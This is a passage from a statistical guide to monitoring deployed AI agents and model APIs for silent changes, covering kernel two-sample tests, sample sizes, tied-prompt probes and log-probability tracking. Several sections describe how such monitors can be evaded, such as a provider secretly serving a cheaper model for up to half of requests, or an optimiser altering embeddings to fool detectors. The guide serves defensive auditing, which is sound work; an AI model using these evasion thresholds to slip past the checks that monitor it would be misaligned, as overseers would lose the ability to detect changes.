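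where $m_P$ and $m_Q$ are the average vectors of the reference and current distributions. The factor $1/\sigma^2$ applies equally to every shuffle, so it doesn't affect the p-value. Andersson and Molén (2026), in *Finite-Probe Total-Variation Certificates for Finite-Basis Drifting Models*, prove a similar result for a quantity used to train generative models: with a large enough bandwidth, it compares only means.

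An earlier example shows how much power the test can lose when the bandwidth is too large. Half of an agent's runs had embeddings 60 degrees to one side of $(1,0)$ and half 60 degrees to the other. An update then moved every run, putting 75% at $(1,0)$ and 25% at $(-1,0)$, which left the average unchanged. With $\sigma = 1$, the squared MMD is 0.27. With 200 runs per sample, chance adds about 0.004 to the biased estimate, so the test would almost always reject. With $\sigma = 10$, the squared MMD is 0.000056 and chance adds 0.000074, so the test would detect the change only about one time in ten.

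### Distances in 768 dimensions

Embedding models commonly represent each text with several hundred numbers, and Yang's monitoring simulations used 768. Suppose that all 768 coordinates are independent standard normal variables. The difference between two runs has variance 2 in each coordinate, so the squared distance averages 1,536, with a standard deviation of 78. About 95% of pairs of runs are between 37 and 41 apart.

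In high dimensions, the distances between pairs of points become nearly equal, which statisticians call distance concentration. With $d$ independent Gaussian coordinates of equal variance, the standard deviation of the squared distance is $\sqrt{2/d}$ times its average, or 50% for eight coordinates but only 5% for 768. The distance between two runs is then a poor guide to whether they are alike.

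It also makes the bandwidth easy to get badly wrong. At $\sigma = 1$, a typical pair scores $e^{-768}$, which is too small for double-precision arithmetic, so the computer stores zero. The median heuristic avoids this by setting $\sigma$ to the median distance between pairs of data points, here about 39. A typical pair then scores 0.61, compared with 0.995 at ten times that bandwidth. Garreau and colleagues note that definitions of the heuristic vary. They and some others divide the median by $\sqrt{2}$, which lowers the typical score to 0.37.

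The coordinates of real embeddings are correlated, so distances vary more than this example suggests. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along the data's principal axes (the uncorrelated directions of greatest variation), roughly Gaussian data have the same relative spread of distances as

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

independent coordinates. An operator can estimate this effective dimension from the pooled runs.

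Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, measured the dimension of real embeddings in two other ways, using newsgroup posts that a small language model had turned into vectors of 384 numbers. Capturing 90% of the variance took 160 principal axes, but an estimate based on nearest-neighbour distances gave a dimension of only about eight. The two figures can differ this much because data can lie near a curved surface that has few dimensions locally but bends through many.

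The kernel's scores depend strongly on the effective dimension. With the median bandwidth, 80% of pairs score between 0.59 and 0.63 when there are 768 independent coordinates, and between 0.40 and 0.79 when there are eight. The kernel therefore distinguishes close runs from distant ones much more clearly with eight coordinates.

### How dimension affects power

Reddi and colleagues found that kernel tests seemed to work almost as well in many dimensions as in few because of how researchers had set up early simulations. In one experiment by Gretton and colleagues, the two distributions' means differed by the same amount in every coordinate. Each new coordinate therefore added evidence of the change, so the problem became easier as the dimension grew.

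Reddi and colleagues keep the difficulty constant by fixing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two distributions. For two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation $s$ in every coordinate and means a distance $\Delta$ apart, it equals $\Delta^2/(2s^2)$. Shifting the mean of one coordinate by one standard deviation gives a divergence of 0.5 in any number of dimensions, while shifting the means of all 768 coordinates by that much gives 384.

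Reddi and colleagues held the divergence between the two distributions fixed and found that power fell as the dimension rose, at every bandwidth they tried. The distributions differed in only one coordinate, but the kernel weighs all coordinates equally, so the others only added noise. For Gaussian distributions with different means, the median heuristic gave the highest power.

The formula behind this result, written with $\sigma$ as the bandwidth, is

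$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{\sigma^2\left(1+2s^2/\sigma^2\right)^{d/2+1}}$$

The squared MMD is largest at $\sigma = s\sqrt{d}$, which is the median distance divided by $\sqrt{2}$. If $\sigma$ is too small, the squared MMD shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows, because of the power of $d/2+1$ in the denominator. If $\sigma$ is too large, the squared MMD shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$.

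A larger MMD doesn't always mean more power, because the bandwidth also affects how much the estimate varies by chance. The table shows both effects for 768 coordinates and 200 runs per sample, when one coordinate moves by one standard deviation. The last column divides the true squared MMD by the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate when nothing has changed.

| Bandwidth | Score of a typical pair | True squared MMD | MMD relative to chance |
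|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 5 | $5 \times 10^{-14}$ | $5 \times 10^{-15}$ | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 | 2.4 |
| 39 (median) | 0.61 | 0.0004 | 2.6 |
| 392 | 0.995 | 0.000006 | 2.6 |

Increasing the bandwidth from the median to ten times the median reduces the squared MMD by a factor of about 60, but it reduces the chance variation just as much. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) generalise this in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*. They prove that, for a difference in averages in high dimensions, the power doesn't depend on the bandwidth once it is well above the median, and equals that of a test designed only to compare averages. Their proof doesn't cover the median itself, but their simulations suggest that the result holds there too.

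When every coordinate has the same variance and the coordinates are uncorrelated, their theorem gives an explicit approximation. With $n$ runs in each sample and a shift of $\Psi = \Delta/s$ standard deviations, the power at a 5% threshold is

$$\Phi\left(-1.645\sqrt{\frac{d}{d+n\Psi^2}} + \frac{\Psi^2}{\sqrt{8d/n^2 + 8\Psi^2/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For 200 runs per sample and a shift of one standard deviation, the power is above 99% with eight coordinates, 79% with 768 and 36% with 3,072.

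These figures assume that the statistic uses every pair of runs. A faster version uses each run only once, and Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2014), in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing*, derive its power for the same kind of shift. With 768 coordinates and 200 runs per sample, their formula gives a power of 7%, compared with 79% when the statistic uses every pair. Comparing all pairs among 400 runs takes very little computing time, so an operator has no reason to use the faster version.

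The median heuristic did less well on Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian ones. Reddi and colleagues tested these with a Laplace kernel, in which the score falls exponentially with the distance instead of its square. Bandwidths proportional to $d$ or $d^2$ gave more power than the median heuristic's bandwidth, which was proportional to $\sqrt{d}$.

The cause may be that the kernel and the heuristic used different distances. In the derivation, the Laplace kernel sums the absolute differences across coordinates, and this sum grows in proportion to $d$. The heuristic used Euclidean distances, which grow in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. Taking the median of the kernel's own distances would have given a bandwidth of the right order. The experiment is therefore better evidence against mixing the two distances than against the heuristic itself.

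### Changes the median heuristic can miss

The results so far concern a change in the average, but an update can also make an agent's behaviour more or less varied. For example, a lower temperature could make its replies more alike without moving their average embedding. In *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, Song and Chen (2020) tested the median heuristic on both kinds of change, using simulated Gaussian data with 50 correlated coordinates and 50 points in each sample.

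| Change between samples | Rejections in 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|
| Average of every coordinate up by 0.21 | 91.2% |
| The same, and variance up by 4% | 88.6% |
| Variance up by 10%, same average | 7.1% |

Adding a second difference between the samples slightly reduced the test's power. When only the variance changed, the test rejected only slightly more often than it would with no change.

This happens because the squared MMD adds two differences in similarity that nearly cancel. Suppose the average squared distance is 100 within the earlier sample and 110 within the later, more varied one. If the two samples have the same mean, the average squared distance between them is 105. At the median bandwidth, the kernel gives pairs at these distances a similarity of 0.6211 within the earlier sample, 0.5923 within the later one and 0.6065 between the two. The earlier runs are more similar to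 one another than to the later runs, by 0.0146, while the later runs are less similar to one another than to the earlier runs, by 0.0143. The first difference is positive and the second negative, so the squared MMD is only 0.0003.

Song and Chen propose a statistic that avoids this. It measures how far each sample's internal similarity is from its average over all shuffles, then combines the two deviations so that opposite signs do not cancel. In their simulations, it detected shifts in the average about as well as the MMD and changes in spread much better. An operator who wants to keep the ordinary MMD can run a second permutation test on the difference between the two within-sample averages and correct for running two tests.

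Garreau and colleagues compared the median heuristic's bandwidth with the one that maximised the test's estimated power, using one-dimensional data. The two were almost identical for large shifts in the mean. For changes in variance, the heuristic's bandwidth was again too large, but this reduced power only slightly when the change was small. The near-total failure in Song and Chen's simulation therefore depends on the number of dimensions as well as the type of change.

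More runs can reveal subtler differences. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, study bandwidths of the same order as the median pairwise distance when the total number of runs in both samples, $N$, grows along with the number of coordinates, $p$. If $N$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{p}$, the test detects only differences in the averages and in the total variance. If $N$ grows faster than that but more slowly than $p^{3/2}$, the test mainly detects differences in averages, variances and correlations. Detecting differences in the shape of the distribution, such as more frequent extreme values, requires $N$ to grow faster still.

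For 768 coordinates, $\sqrt{p}$ and $p^{3/2}$ are about 28 and 21,000. These are growth rates rather than cut-offs, but 400 runs is so far below 21,000 that an operator shouldn't expect to detect a change in shape alone. Yan and Zhang assume that no single direction dominates the variation. In real embeddings a few directions may dominate, and the test may then behave as it would in fewer dimensions. The energy distance needs no bandwidth, but the same theory covers it and it has the same limits.

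A wide kernel also makes it hard to detect a new behaviour that appears in a small share of runs. Suppose an update makes 10 of 200 runs end in nearly the same unusual way. These 10 runs form 90 of the 39,800 ordered pairs in the sample, and each of those pairs has a similarity close to 1. If pairs of unrelated runs score about 0.607, the 10 runs raise the average similarity to about 0.608, an increase that normal variation can easily hide. With a narrower kernel that scores unrelated pairs close to 0, the average rises from almost 0 to about 0.002, and the 10 runs account for nearly all of it.

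Kaleche demonstrated the effect on real embeddings. The experiment made the embeddings in a window less varied, then transformed them to restore their original average and covariance exactly. It measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a changed window gets a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The MMD reached only 0.60 with the median heuristic, but 1.00 with a bandwidth of a quarter of the median or less.

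The median can also be unsuitable when an agent handles a mixture of tasks. If there are 20 equally common tasks, only about 5% of pairs involve the same task, so the median mostly measures how much the tasks differ. Suppose runs on different tasks are typically 1.2 apart, runs on the same task are 0.3 apart, and an update puts new runs on each task 0.6 from the old ones. At a bandwidth of 1.2, the similarity between old and new runs on the same task falls only from 0.97 to 0.88, whereas at 0.3 it falls from 0.61 to 0.14. The operator can avoid this problem by comparing only runs on the same task, as AgentProv does, and taking the median of those distances.

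### Combining bandwidths

An operator who doesn't know what kind of change to expect can test several bandwidths at once. A reasonable set is 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1 and 2 times the median distance between the pooled runs. This choice follows the tuning rule from the previous section.

The simplest way to combine five tests is the Bonferroni correction, which lowers each threshold from 5% to 1%. In the example with 768 coordinates and a shift of one standard deviation, that would reduce the power of the test at the median bandwidth from 79% to 58%. The correction is stricter than necessary, because statistics at neighbouring bandwidths tend to rise and fall together.

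MMDAgg, a method for aggregating MMD tests, accounts for this overlap. It computes the MMD at each bandwidth and rejects if any value exceeds its own threshold. It uses shuffles to set these thresholds as low as the limit on the overall false-alarm rate allows. MMD-FUSE instead scales the statistics to make them comparable and merges them into one number close to the largest scaled value. A single permutation test on that number gives the p-value.

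Both methods use all the runs for testing, but they have somewhat less power than a test at the best single bandwidth, which the operator couldn't have known in advance. When the dimension is high, bandwidths above the median give nearly the same results, so adding several of them loses little power but also brings little benefit. Adding smaller bandwidths is more useful, since those can detect clusters and changes in shape. Neither method helps if every bandwidth in the set is unsuitable.

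### Learning a kernel

Another option is to split each sample, as described in the previous section, and choose the bandwidth with the highest estimated power on the part set aside for tuning. The usual criterion is the squared MMD divided by its estimated standard deviation, since a large MMD alone doesn't guarantee high power.

Splitting the samples greatly reduces the test's power. If the operator uses half of the 200 runs in each sample to choose the bandwidth, the power in the same example falls from 79% to 36%, even if the chosen bandwidth is ideal. For a shift in the average, the median heuristic, which requires no learning, would have done better. Splitting is worthwhile only when the heuristic would probably miss the change, as it did with the change in variance.

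A deep kernel extends this approach by using a neural network to convert each run to a new vector before the kernel compares them. Training adjusts the network and the bandwidth together to maximise the same criterion. The network can learn to ignore the hundreds of coordinates that haven't changed, which a Gaussian kernel with a single bandwidth cannot do. But the network has many more parameters to fit, and with only 100 training runs per sample it may learn chance differences that don't recur in the other half of the data.

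An operator with a long history of updates can train a kernel on runs from before and after past updates, instead of splitting the current samples. If the operator fixes the kernel before collecting new data, all the new runs remain available for the test and the false-alarm guarantee still holds. The kernel will be best at detecting changes like the past ones, so it makes sense to combine it with kernels that use a few ordinary bandwidths.

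### Reducing the dimension

The operator can also reduce the number of coordinates before computing distances. Principal component analysis does this by keeping the directions in which the pooled runs vary most, without using the sample labels. Kaleche cites a 2019 benchmark by Rabanser and colleagues in which two-sample tests on reduced data were the strongest family of methods for detecting shifts.

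If nine directions contain the entire one-standard-deviation shift, reducing the 768 coordinates to those nine raises the power from 79% to over 99%. If the shift lies entirely outside them, the test rejects only 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. Choosing nine directions at random would preserve about 1% of the squared shift on average and give a power of about 8%.

Principal component analysis improves on choosing directions at random only if the change lies in directions along which the embeddings already vary a lot. For an agent, those directions may mostly reflect the subject of the task, whereas an update might affect a detail of how the agent works. Subtracting each task's average embedding from its runs before reducing the dimension would remove much of the variation due to subject. The operator should compute those averages from both samples combined, because subtracting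 separate averages for each period would also remove any shift in the average between periods.

### Matching the bandwidth to the size of the change

Kaleche proposes a more specific rule, which is to set the bandwidth equal to the spatial size of the change the operator wants to detect. If an update gathers some runs into a cluster of radius $\varepsilon$, then $\sigma \approx \varepsilon$. The preprint derives a lower limit on how complex a test must be to detect a feature of a given size, but the proof covers only tests based on polynomials, and the MMD with a Gaussian kernel is not such a test. The evidence for the bandwidth rule therefore comes from experiments.

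Kaleche took windows of 200 text embeddings, replaced a small fraction of the points with a cluster of known radius, and recorded which of 24 bandwidths gave the highest AUC. Kaleche ran this three times at each of three cluster sizes, for each of three combinations of embedding model and text collection. One of the 27 runs had no clear best bandwidth. In the other 26, the median ratio of the best bandwidth to the cluster's radius was 1.12, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 1.01 and 1.52.

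The full range was much wider, from 0.65 to 4.07. For one combination and cluster size, the ratios in the three repetitions were 4.07, 0.94 and 4.06. Detection there had two peaks of almost equal height, one near the cluster's radius and one near the median distance between all points, and small random differences decided which was higher. The median heuristic would have worked about as well as the proposed rule in those repetitions. Kaleche reports that a peak near the cluster's radius appeared in every repetition and advises looking for that peak instead of the overall maximum.

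The rule is plausible, since a kernel much wider than a cluster barely distinguishes it from its surroundings, and a much narrower one gives even the cluster's own members low similarity. But the evidence comes from a single preprint by an independent researcher, and all the changes it tested were artificial. A real update may shift thousands of runs slightly or create several clusters of different sizes, in which case no single radius describes it. The preprint also doesn't give the formula for its kernel. If it used $\exp(-r^2/\sigma^2)$, the median ratio of 1.12 would become 0.79 in the convention used here. The code is public, so other researchers can check the formula and repeat the measurements on agent runs.

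The main practical difficulty is that the operator needs to know the size of a change before detecting it. Kaleche tried to estimate the size by comparing how many close neighbours points had in changed and unchanged windows. The estimates were 1.6 to 3 times too large, so the experiment used half of each estimate as the bandwidth. This gave an AUC of 0.95 in both cases tested, although the best AUC in the earlier search over bandwidths had been only 0.83 for one of them. A halved estimate should not beat the best result of a full search by that much, so the AUC must vary considerably between sets of windows.

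Estimating the size of the change from the two samples under test would also use their labels, so the restrictions of the tuning rule would apply. It is safer to measure a known change made on purpose. For example, the operator could run the same probes with and without a 25-word limit in the system prompt, like the one Anthropic added to Claude Code, and measure how far the embeddings move. A combined test can use that distance as one bandwidth and the median as another, to detect changes of a different size.

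A bandwidth matched to the change may also help against a provider that tries to hide the change. Kaleche used an optimiser to alter embeddings while preserving their average, covariance, nearest-neighbour distances and kurtosis (a measure of how often extreme values occur). Detectors based on the last three did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.64, while the MMD at a matched bandwidth reached 1.00. It still reached 1.00 when the optimiser was also set to evade the MMD. The preprint tested only one optimiser, with a limited budget. That optimiser changed the embeddings directly, whereas a provider could change them only through what the agent writes.

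## How many runs are needed, and which changes are missed

Even with a suitable kernel, a test misses changes if the samples are too small. The operator can calculate in advance how many runs are needed to detect a given change. For some changes, switching to a different kind of test is more efficient than adding runs.

### Planning the sample

The operator should first decide on the smallest change worth detecting, since this affects the number of runs more than anything else. The choice depends on how much harm the change could do. Two extra shell calls per hundred runs may not matter, but two extra file deletions probably would.

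For a single rate that changes from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with average $\bar p$, a two-sided test at the 5% threshold has 80% power when each sample contains about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the threshold and the power. In the running example, the shell rate starts at 20%.

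| Shell rate after the update | Runs needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 40% | 80 |
| 30% | 290 |
| 25% | 1,090 |
| 22% | 6,500 |

Halving the change to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Old runs are often easier to get than new ones because they are already in the logs, and adding them to the reference sample helps up to a point. With 200 runs on each side, the test detects a rise from 20% to 30% about 64% of the time. Increasing the reference sample to 1,000 runs raises this to 86%, but with only 200 new runs it can't go above about 92%, however many old runs are added.

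No simple formula gives the power of a kernel test on whole runs, so the operator has to estimate it by simulation. They draw two samples of the planned sizes from a large store of reference runs, introduce the change into one sample, and carry out the complete test, including the shuffles. They repeat this several hundred times, and the share of repetitions in which the test rejects is the estimated power. With 400 repetitions, an estimate of 80% has a standard error of two percentage points.

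The operator can introduce the change by editing the data. For example, raising the shell rate from 20% to 30% means relabelling the first call as a shell call in one in eight of the runs that start with another tool. This works for a test on first tool calls but is less realistic for tests on text or embeddings, because the rest of each relabelled run continues as if the agent had made the original call. For those tests, the operator can run the agent with a deliberate alteration, such as a missing tool or a shorter system prompt, and mix the resulting runs into the reference runs in a chosen proportion.

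The store should be large enough that the operator never has to draw the same run twice. Repeated draws create identical pairs that would never occur in real data. A narrow kernel is sensitive to these pairs, so the simulation can overstate the power.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* applies the same idea to models with a benchmark called TinyChange, which has 58 altered versions of each model, with alterations that increase in size by powers of two. One series deletes a share of the weights, from 1 in 1,024 up to all of them. With ten replies per prompt, Model Equality Testing reliably distinguished altered models from the original (an AUC of 0.9 or more) only when at least half the weights were deleted. A comparison of accuracy on 100 algebra questions did so when at least 1 in 16 were deleted. An operator can build a similar series for an agent by mixing altered runs into a sample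 of normal ones, at shares of 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, and finding the smallest share that the test detects with 80% power.

### When the test does not reject

Suppose 50 of the 200 later runs had started with the shell instead of 60. The rate would have risen from 20% to 25%, with a p-value of 0.23. This result wouldn't show that the agent is unchanged, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference, from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 13, includes both no change and the 10-point rise that worried the operator. To claim that the agent is stable, the operator needs to set a tolerance in advance and obtain an interval entirely within it.

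A non-significant result is more reassuring when the test has more power. Suppose 30% of updates raise the shell rate from 20% to 30% and the rest leave it unchanged. If a test with 200 runs on each side doesn't reject, the probability that the rate has risen falls from 30% to 14%. If those updates instead raise the rate to 22%, the probability falls only to 29%. The squared MMD has no natural units, so an operator who reports a non-significant kernel test should state which simulated changes the test would have detected, and how often.

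Wang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with versions whose weights had been compressed to 8 bits. None of the three tests they ran (AgentProv, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based uniformity test) detected the change in either model. This is unsurprising for Llama, since Model Equality Testing had 8% power against 8-bit weights in the earlier simulations.

### Detection rates for 630 pairs of models

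Wang and colleagues also measured how AgentProv's detection rate depends on the number of templates (requests that offer several equivalent tools) and the number of samples per template. They compared every pair among 36 open-weight models.

| Templates | 5 samples each | 10 samples each | 25 samples each | 50 samples each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.7% | 66.7% | 92.7% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 60.5% | 91.9% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
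| 20 | 65.6% | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 30 | 64.4% | 95.2% | 100% | 100% |

For the same number of tool choices, repeating templates usually detected more pairs than adding new ones. Thirty templates with ten samples each detected 95.2% of the pairs, while 60 templates with five samples each detected 68.6%, though both designs take 300 tool choices. If all templates separate two models equally well, doubling the samples per template doubles the ratio of the squared MMD to its chance variation, while doubling the number of templates multiplies that ratio by only $\sqrt{2}$. Templates beyond the first 20 added even less than that, probably because they separated the models less well.

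A test with only a few templates may miss a difference between two models because they happen to agree on those templates. Five templates with 50 samples each distinguished slightly fewer pairs of models than ten templates with 25 samples each, though both designs used 250 tool choices. The full design of 20 templates with 50 samples each costs well under a dollar per system at typical prices, so an auditor has little reason to use a smaller one.

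These rates are too optimistic for monitoring, because different models are much easier to tell apart than two versions of one agent. The 36 models came from different developers or differed in size or training, so their tool preferences could differ on many templates at once. A small update may shift a few preferences slightly. If an update changes every tool's probability by half as much as a replacement model would, the squared MMD is a quarter as large, and the operator needs about four times as many samples for the same power.

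Some updates are large. A version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason at length was about 14 times as far from the other four Qwen3 models as they were from one another. The operator should therefore base the plan on simulated changes to their own agent rather than on the table.

### Changes that affect only some runs

A routing fault or a staged rollout may affect only a fraction $f$ of runs. If the affected runs follow the distribution $Q$ and the rest still follow $P$, the average vector of the current distribution is $(1-f)\mu_P + f\mu_Q$. Its difference from $\mu_P$ is $f(\mu_Q-\mu_P)$, so

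$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(P,\,(1-f)P+fQ\big) = f^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)$$

The share of misrouted requests in the Claude Sonnet 4 fault peaked at 16%. At $f=0.16$, the squared MMD is only 2.6% of what it would be if every request were misrouted. When two samples are nearly alike, the chance variation of the squared MMD falls in proportion to $1/n$, so the operator needs about $1/f^2$, or 39, times as many runs for the same power. At the fault's initial rate of 0.8%, they would need more than 15,000 times as many.

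Wang and colleagues tested a case of this kind, in which a provider advertises GPT-4o but secretly answers some requests with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. AgentProv uses the biased estimate of the squared MMD, which stays above zero even when nothing is substituted. The estimate was $0.75\times10^{-5}$ with no substitution and $6.7\times10^{-5}$ with complete substitution. The difference is $5.95\times10^{-5}$, so the formula predicts an estimate of about $(0.75+5.95f^2)\times10^{-5}$ when a fraction $f$ of requests is substituted.

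| Share answered by GPT-4o-mini | Predicted ($\times10^{-5}$) | Observed ($\times10^{-5}$) | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.6 | 4.5 | rejected |
| 70% | 3.7 | 3.6 | rejected |
| 60% | 2.9 | 2.9 | rejected |
| 50% | 2.2 | 2.5 | not rejected |
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.2 | not rejected |

The predictions fit well. If the formula did not allow for the floor, it would predict 0.6 for the last row, half the observed value. At a share of 16%, the substitution would raise the estimate only from 0.75 to about 0.90, far below the level at which the test began to reject.

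A reseller who used the cheaper model for half of all requests would have passed the test. This fits Wang and colleagues' conclusion that a provider can evade the test only by serving the genuine model for a substantial share of requests. When GPT-5.4-mini replaced GPT-5.4, the test missed the substitution even at 60% of requests. Each share was tested only once. Quadrupling the number of samples would roughly halve the smallest share the test can detect.

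If the operator can guess which runs are affected, testing those runs separately makes the change much easier to detect. Suppose an update changes behaviour only in sessions that have been idle for an hour, as the Claude Code bug did, and these make up 10% of runs. In a test on all 200 runs per sample, the unaffected runs reduce the squared MMD to 1% of its full size. Testing only the 20 idle sessions in each sample restores the full size. Chance variation also grows tenfold because there are a tenth as many runs, so the squared MMD is ten times as large relative to chance variation as it was in the full test. The operator should choose such groups in advance and correct for testing several of them.

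### Rare behaviour

A sample can also miss a change because the new behaviour never appears in it. If an updated agent takes a new action in 1% of runs, the probability that 200 runs contain no example is $0.99^{200}$, or 13%. A 95% chance of seeing the action at least once requires about 300 runs, or about 3,000 if it occurs in only 0.1% of runs. If an action never occurs in 200 runs, the operator can rule out only rates above about 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

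Seeing the action once may not make the difference significant. Suppose the operator has decided in advance to count file deletions and to test only for an increase. If 200 reference runs contain no deletions, 200 current runs must contain at least five for the p-value to fall below 5%. At a true rate of 1%, five or more occur only about 5% of the time.

A long history of reference runs makes the count far more sensitive. If 10,000 earlier runs contain no deletion and 200 current runs contain one, the probability that the only deletion among the 10,200 runs would fall in the current sample is 200/10,200, or 2%, if nothing has changed. One deletion is then enough to reject the hypothesis of no change, and the power to detect a current deletion rate of 1% rises to 87%. This works only if the old and new runs have a comparable mix of tasks.

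A general test on all the tools would do much worse. With the same-tool kernel, a new action in 1% of runs adds at most 0.0002 to the squared MMD. In the running example, the estimate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.0065, more than 30 times as much. Even at a rate of 5%, the new action adds at most 0.005. The biased estimate averages 0.0065 when the agent hasn't changed, and the test rejects only if the estimate reaches almost 0.02, so it would usually miss the change. Counting that action in 200 runs on each side would detect the change 97% of the time.

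The count works only for actions the operator thought of beforehand. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) proposes a count that needs no list of actions. The method fits Gaussian clusters to the reference data and measures the share of new points that lie outside all of them. Asadi tested it on seven public datasets, including network traffic, medical images and handwriting, with anomalies mixed into normal data. When anomalies made up 2% of a window, the method's average AUC was 0.86, and none of the eight general detectors it was compared with, including the MMD, averaged more than 0.73.

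Counting the runs that fall outside known clusters can't detect a change in the proportions of known behaviour. If the share of runs with shell calls rises from 20% to 30%, every run still lies inside a known cluster. The count can also fail in high dimensions. With a fixed cluster radius of three standard deviations, almost every normal point in 36 or 64 dimensions fell outside, and the method did no better than guessing. Adjusting the radius for the dimension raised the AUC to 1.00 and 0.89 respectively. With 768-dimensional embeddings, though, the covariance matrix of a single cluster has almost 300,000 parameters, so the operator would have to reduce the dimension first. An operator who wants to detect both rare new actions and broad shifts can run the count alongside a kernel test and correct for multiple testing.

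### Prompts on which the model is nearly undecided

If the question is only whether the underlying model has changed, the auditor can choose prompts that make even a tiny change visible. Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), the method of Chauvin and colleagues, uses prompts for which two next tokens are nearly tied. A language model gives each possible token a score. If one token leads another by a gap $g$ and no other token is close, the probability of the leader at temperature $T$ is

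$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

Suppose the tokens are tied and an update opens a gap of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability changes from 50% to 50.25%, which would take hundreds of thousands of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to over 99.99%, so a few samples are enough. If one token had led by 1 before the update, the model would choose it practically every time at these low temperatures, both before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change to the model becomes easy to detect on a tied prompt and impossible to detect on a prompt with a clear leader.

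In theory, two tokens should almost never be exactly tied, but rounding creates ties in practice, and small variations between servers can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs. B3IT looks for suitable prompts by sending very short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one first token. If two tokens are equally likely, three attempts reveal both with 75% probability. The auditor then collects 50 reference replies for each of five such prompts. Each later check collects three replies per prompt and compares the token frequencies with the reference.

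Three replies are too few to judge a single prompt, because all three will be the same 25% of the time even if the model is unchanged and the tokens are still tied. B3IT reduces this noise by averaging over the prompts. In live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 on altered versions of nine open-weight models, at a cost equivalent to \$2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that also used only output tokens, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 at \$67 a year, about 30 times the cost.

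Chauvin and colleagues then searched for tied prompts on 131 commercial endpoints (a particular model served by a particular provider). With 1,000 candidate prompts, they found at least one tied prompt on 73% of the endpoints. Doubling the candidates and including models that reason before answering raised this to 78%. For monitoring, they used an earlier set of 93 endpoints, 53 of which had a usable prompt. Eight of the 53 changed over 23 days of daily checks. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

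A prompt that is tied for one model is rarely tied for another, so the auditor has to search for new prompts after a confirmed change of model.

### Tracking log-probabilities

If an API returns log-probabilities, the auditor doesn't need tied prompts. Each reply to a one-letter prompt then contains up to 20 log-probabilities instead of a single token, and these can reveal shifts too small to change the token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning and the deletion of 1 weight in 1,024. Hourly checks would cost \$0.14 a year, compared with \$146 for Model Equality Testing in its usual form. But only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned log-probabilities.

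The researchers tracked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes (0.86 per endpoint per year), 34 of them in openly published models. They flagged a change when the difference between two consecutive 24-hour windows was both large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The rule's false-alarm rate is unknown. The researchers asked four providers about the changes, but none confirmed one. Two declined to give details, and two didn't reply.

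### What one-token probes miss

A one-token probe can detect an update as small as a single step of fine-tuning, which may have no practical effect on an agent's work. It can also miss changes that matter. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that a provider could shorten replies by making the model more likely to stop, which might not affect the first token. The paper argues such cases are rare, because most changes to an API alter parameters that influence every token.

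That argument is weaker for agents, whose behaviour also depends on software outside the API. A one-letter prompt sent directly to the model bypasses the agent's harness, tools and memory, so it would not have revealed the word limit in Claude Code's system prompt and can't reveal a redesign of a website the agent uses.

Small differences also accumulate over a run. In the earlier example, the probability of the usual action fell from 0.95 to 0.90 at each of twelve steps. An operator who recorded only the first step would need about 430 runs in each sample to detect this change with 80% power. An operator who recorded whether the agent followed its usual route from start to finish would need only 56.

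One-token probes are therefore most useful as a cheap first check on the model. If a probe detects a change, the operator can run the agent on its full set of probe tasks to see whether its behaviour has changed too. The operator should also run those tasks at regular intervals even when the one-token probes detect no change, because one-token probes don't test the rest of the agent.

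## Testing repeatedly over time

An operator monitoring a deployed agent compares two samples every day or every week, and each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. Controlling the overall chance of a false alarm over months requires either stricter thresholds or a different kind of test.

### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose the operator tests an unchanged agent every day at the 5% threshold, collecting new runs for both samples each time. The probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%.

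The Bonferroni correction lowers each day's threshold to 0.05/30, or about 0.17%. A permutation p-value can be that small only with at least 599 shuffles. The shuffles take little compute, but the lower threshold substantially reduces power. With 200 runs on each side, the probability of detecting a rise in the shell rate from 20% to 30% on a given day falls from 64% to about 20%. The operator must also decide in advance how long to monitor. Spreading the 5% over a year would require 7,299 shuffles a day and reduce power further.

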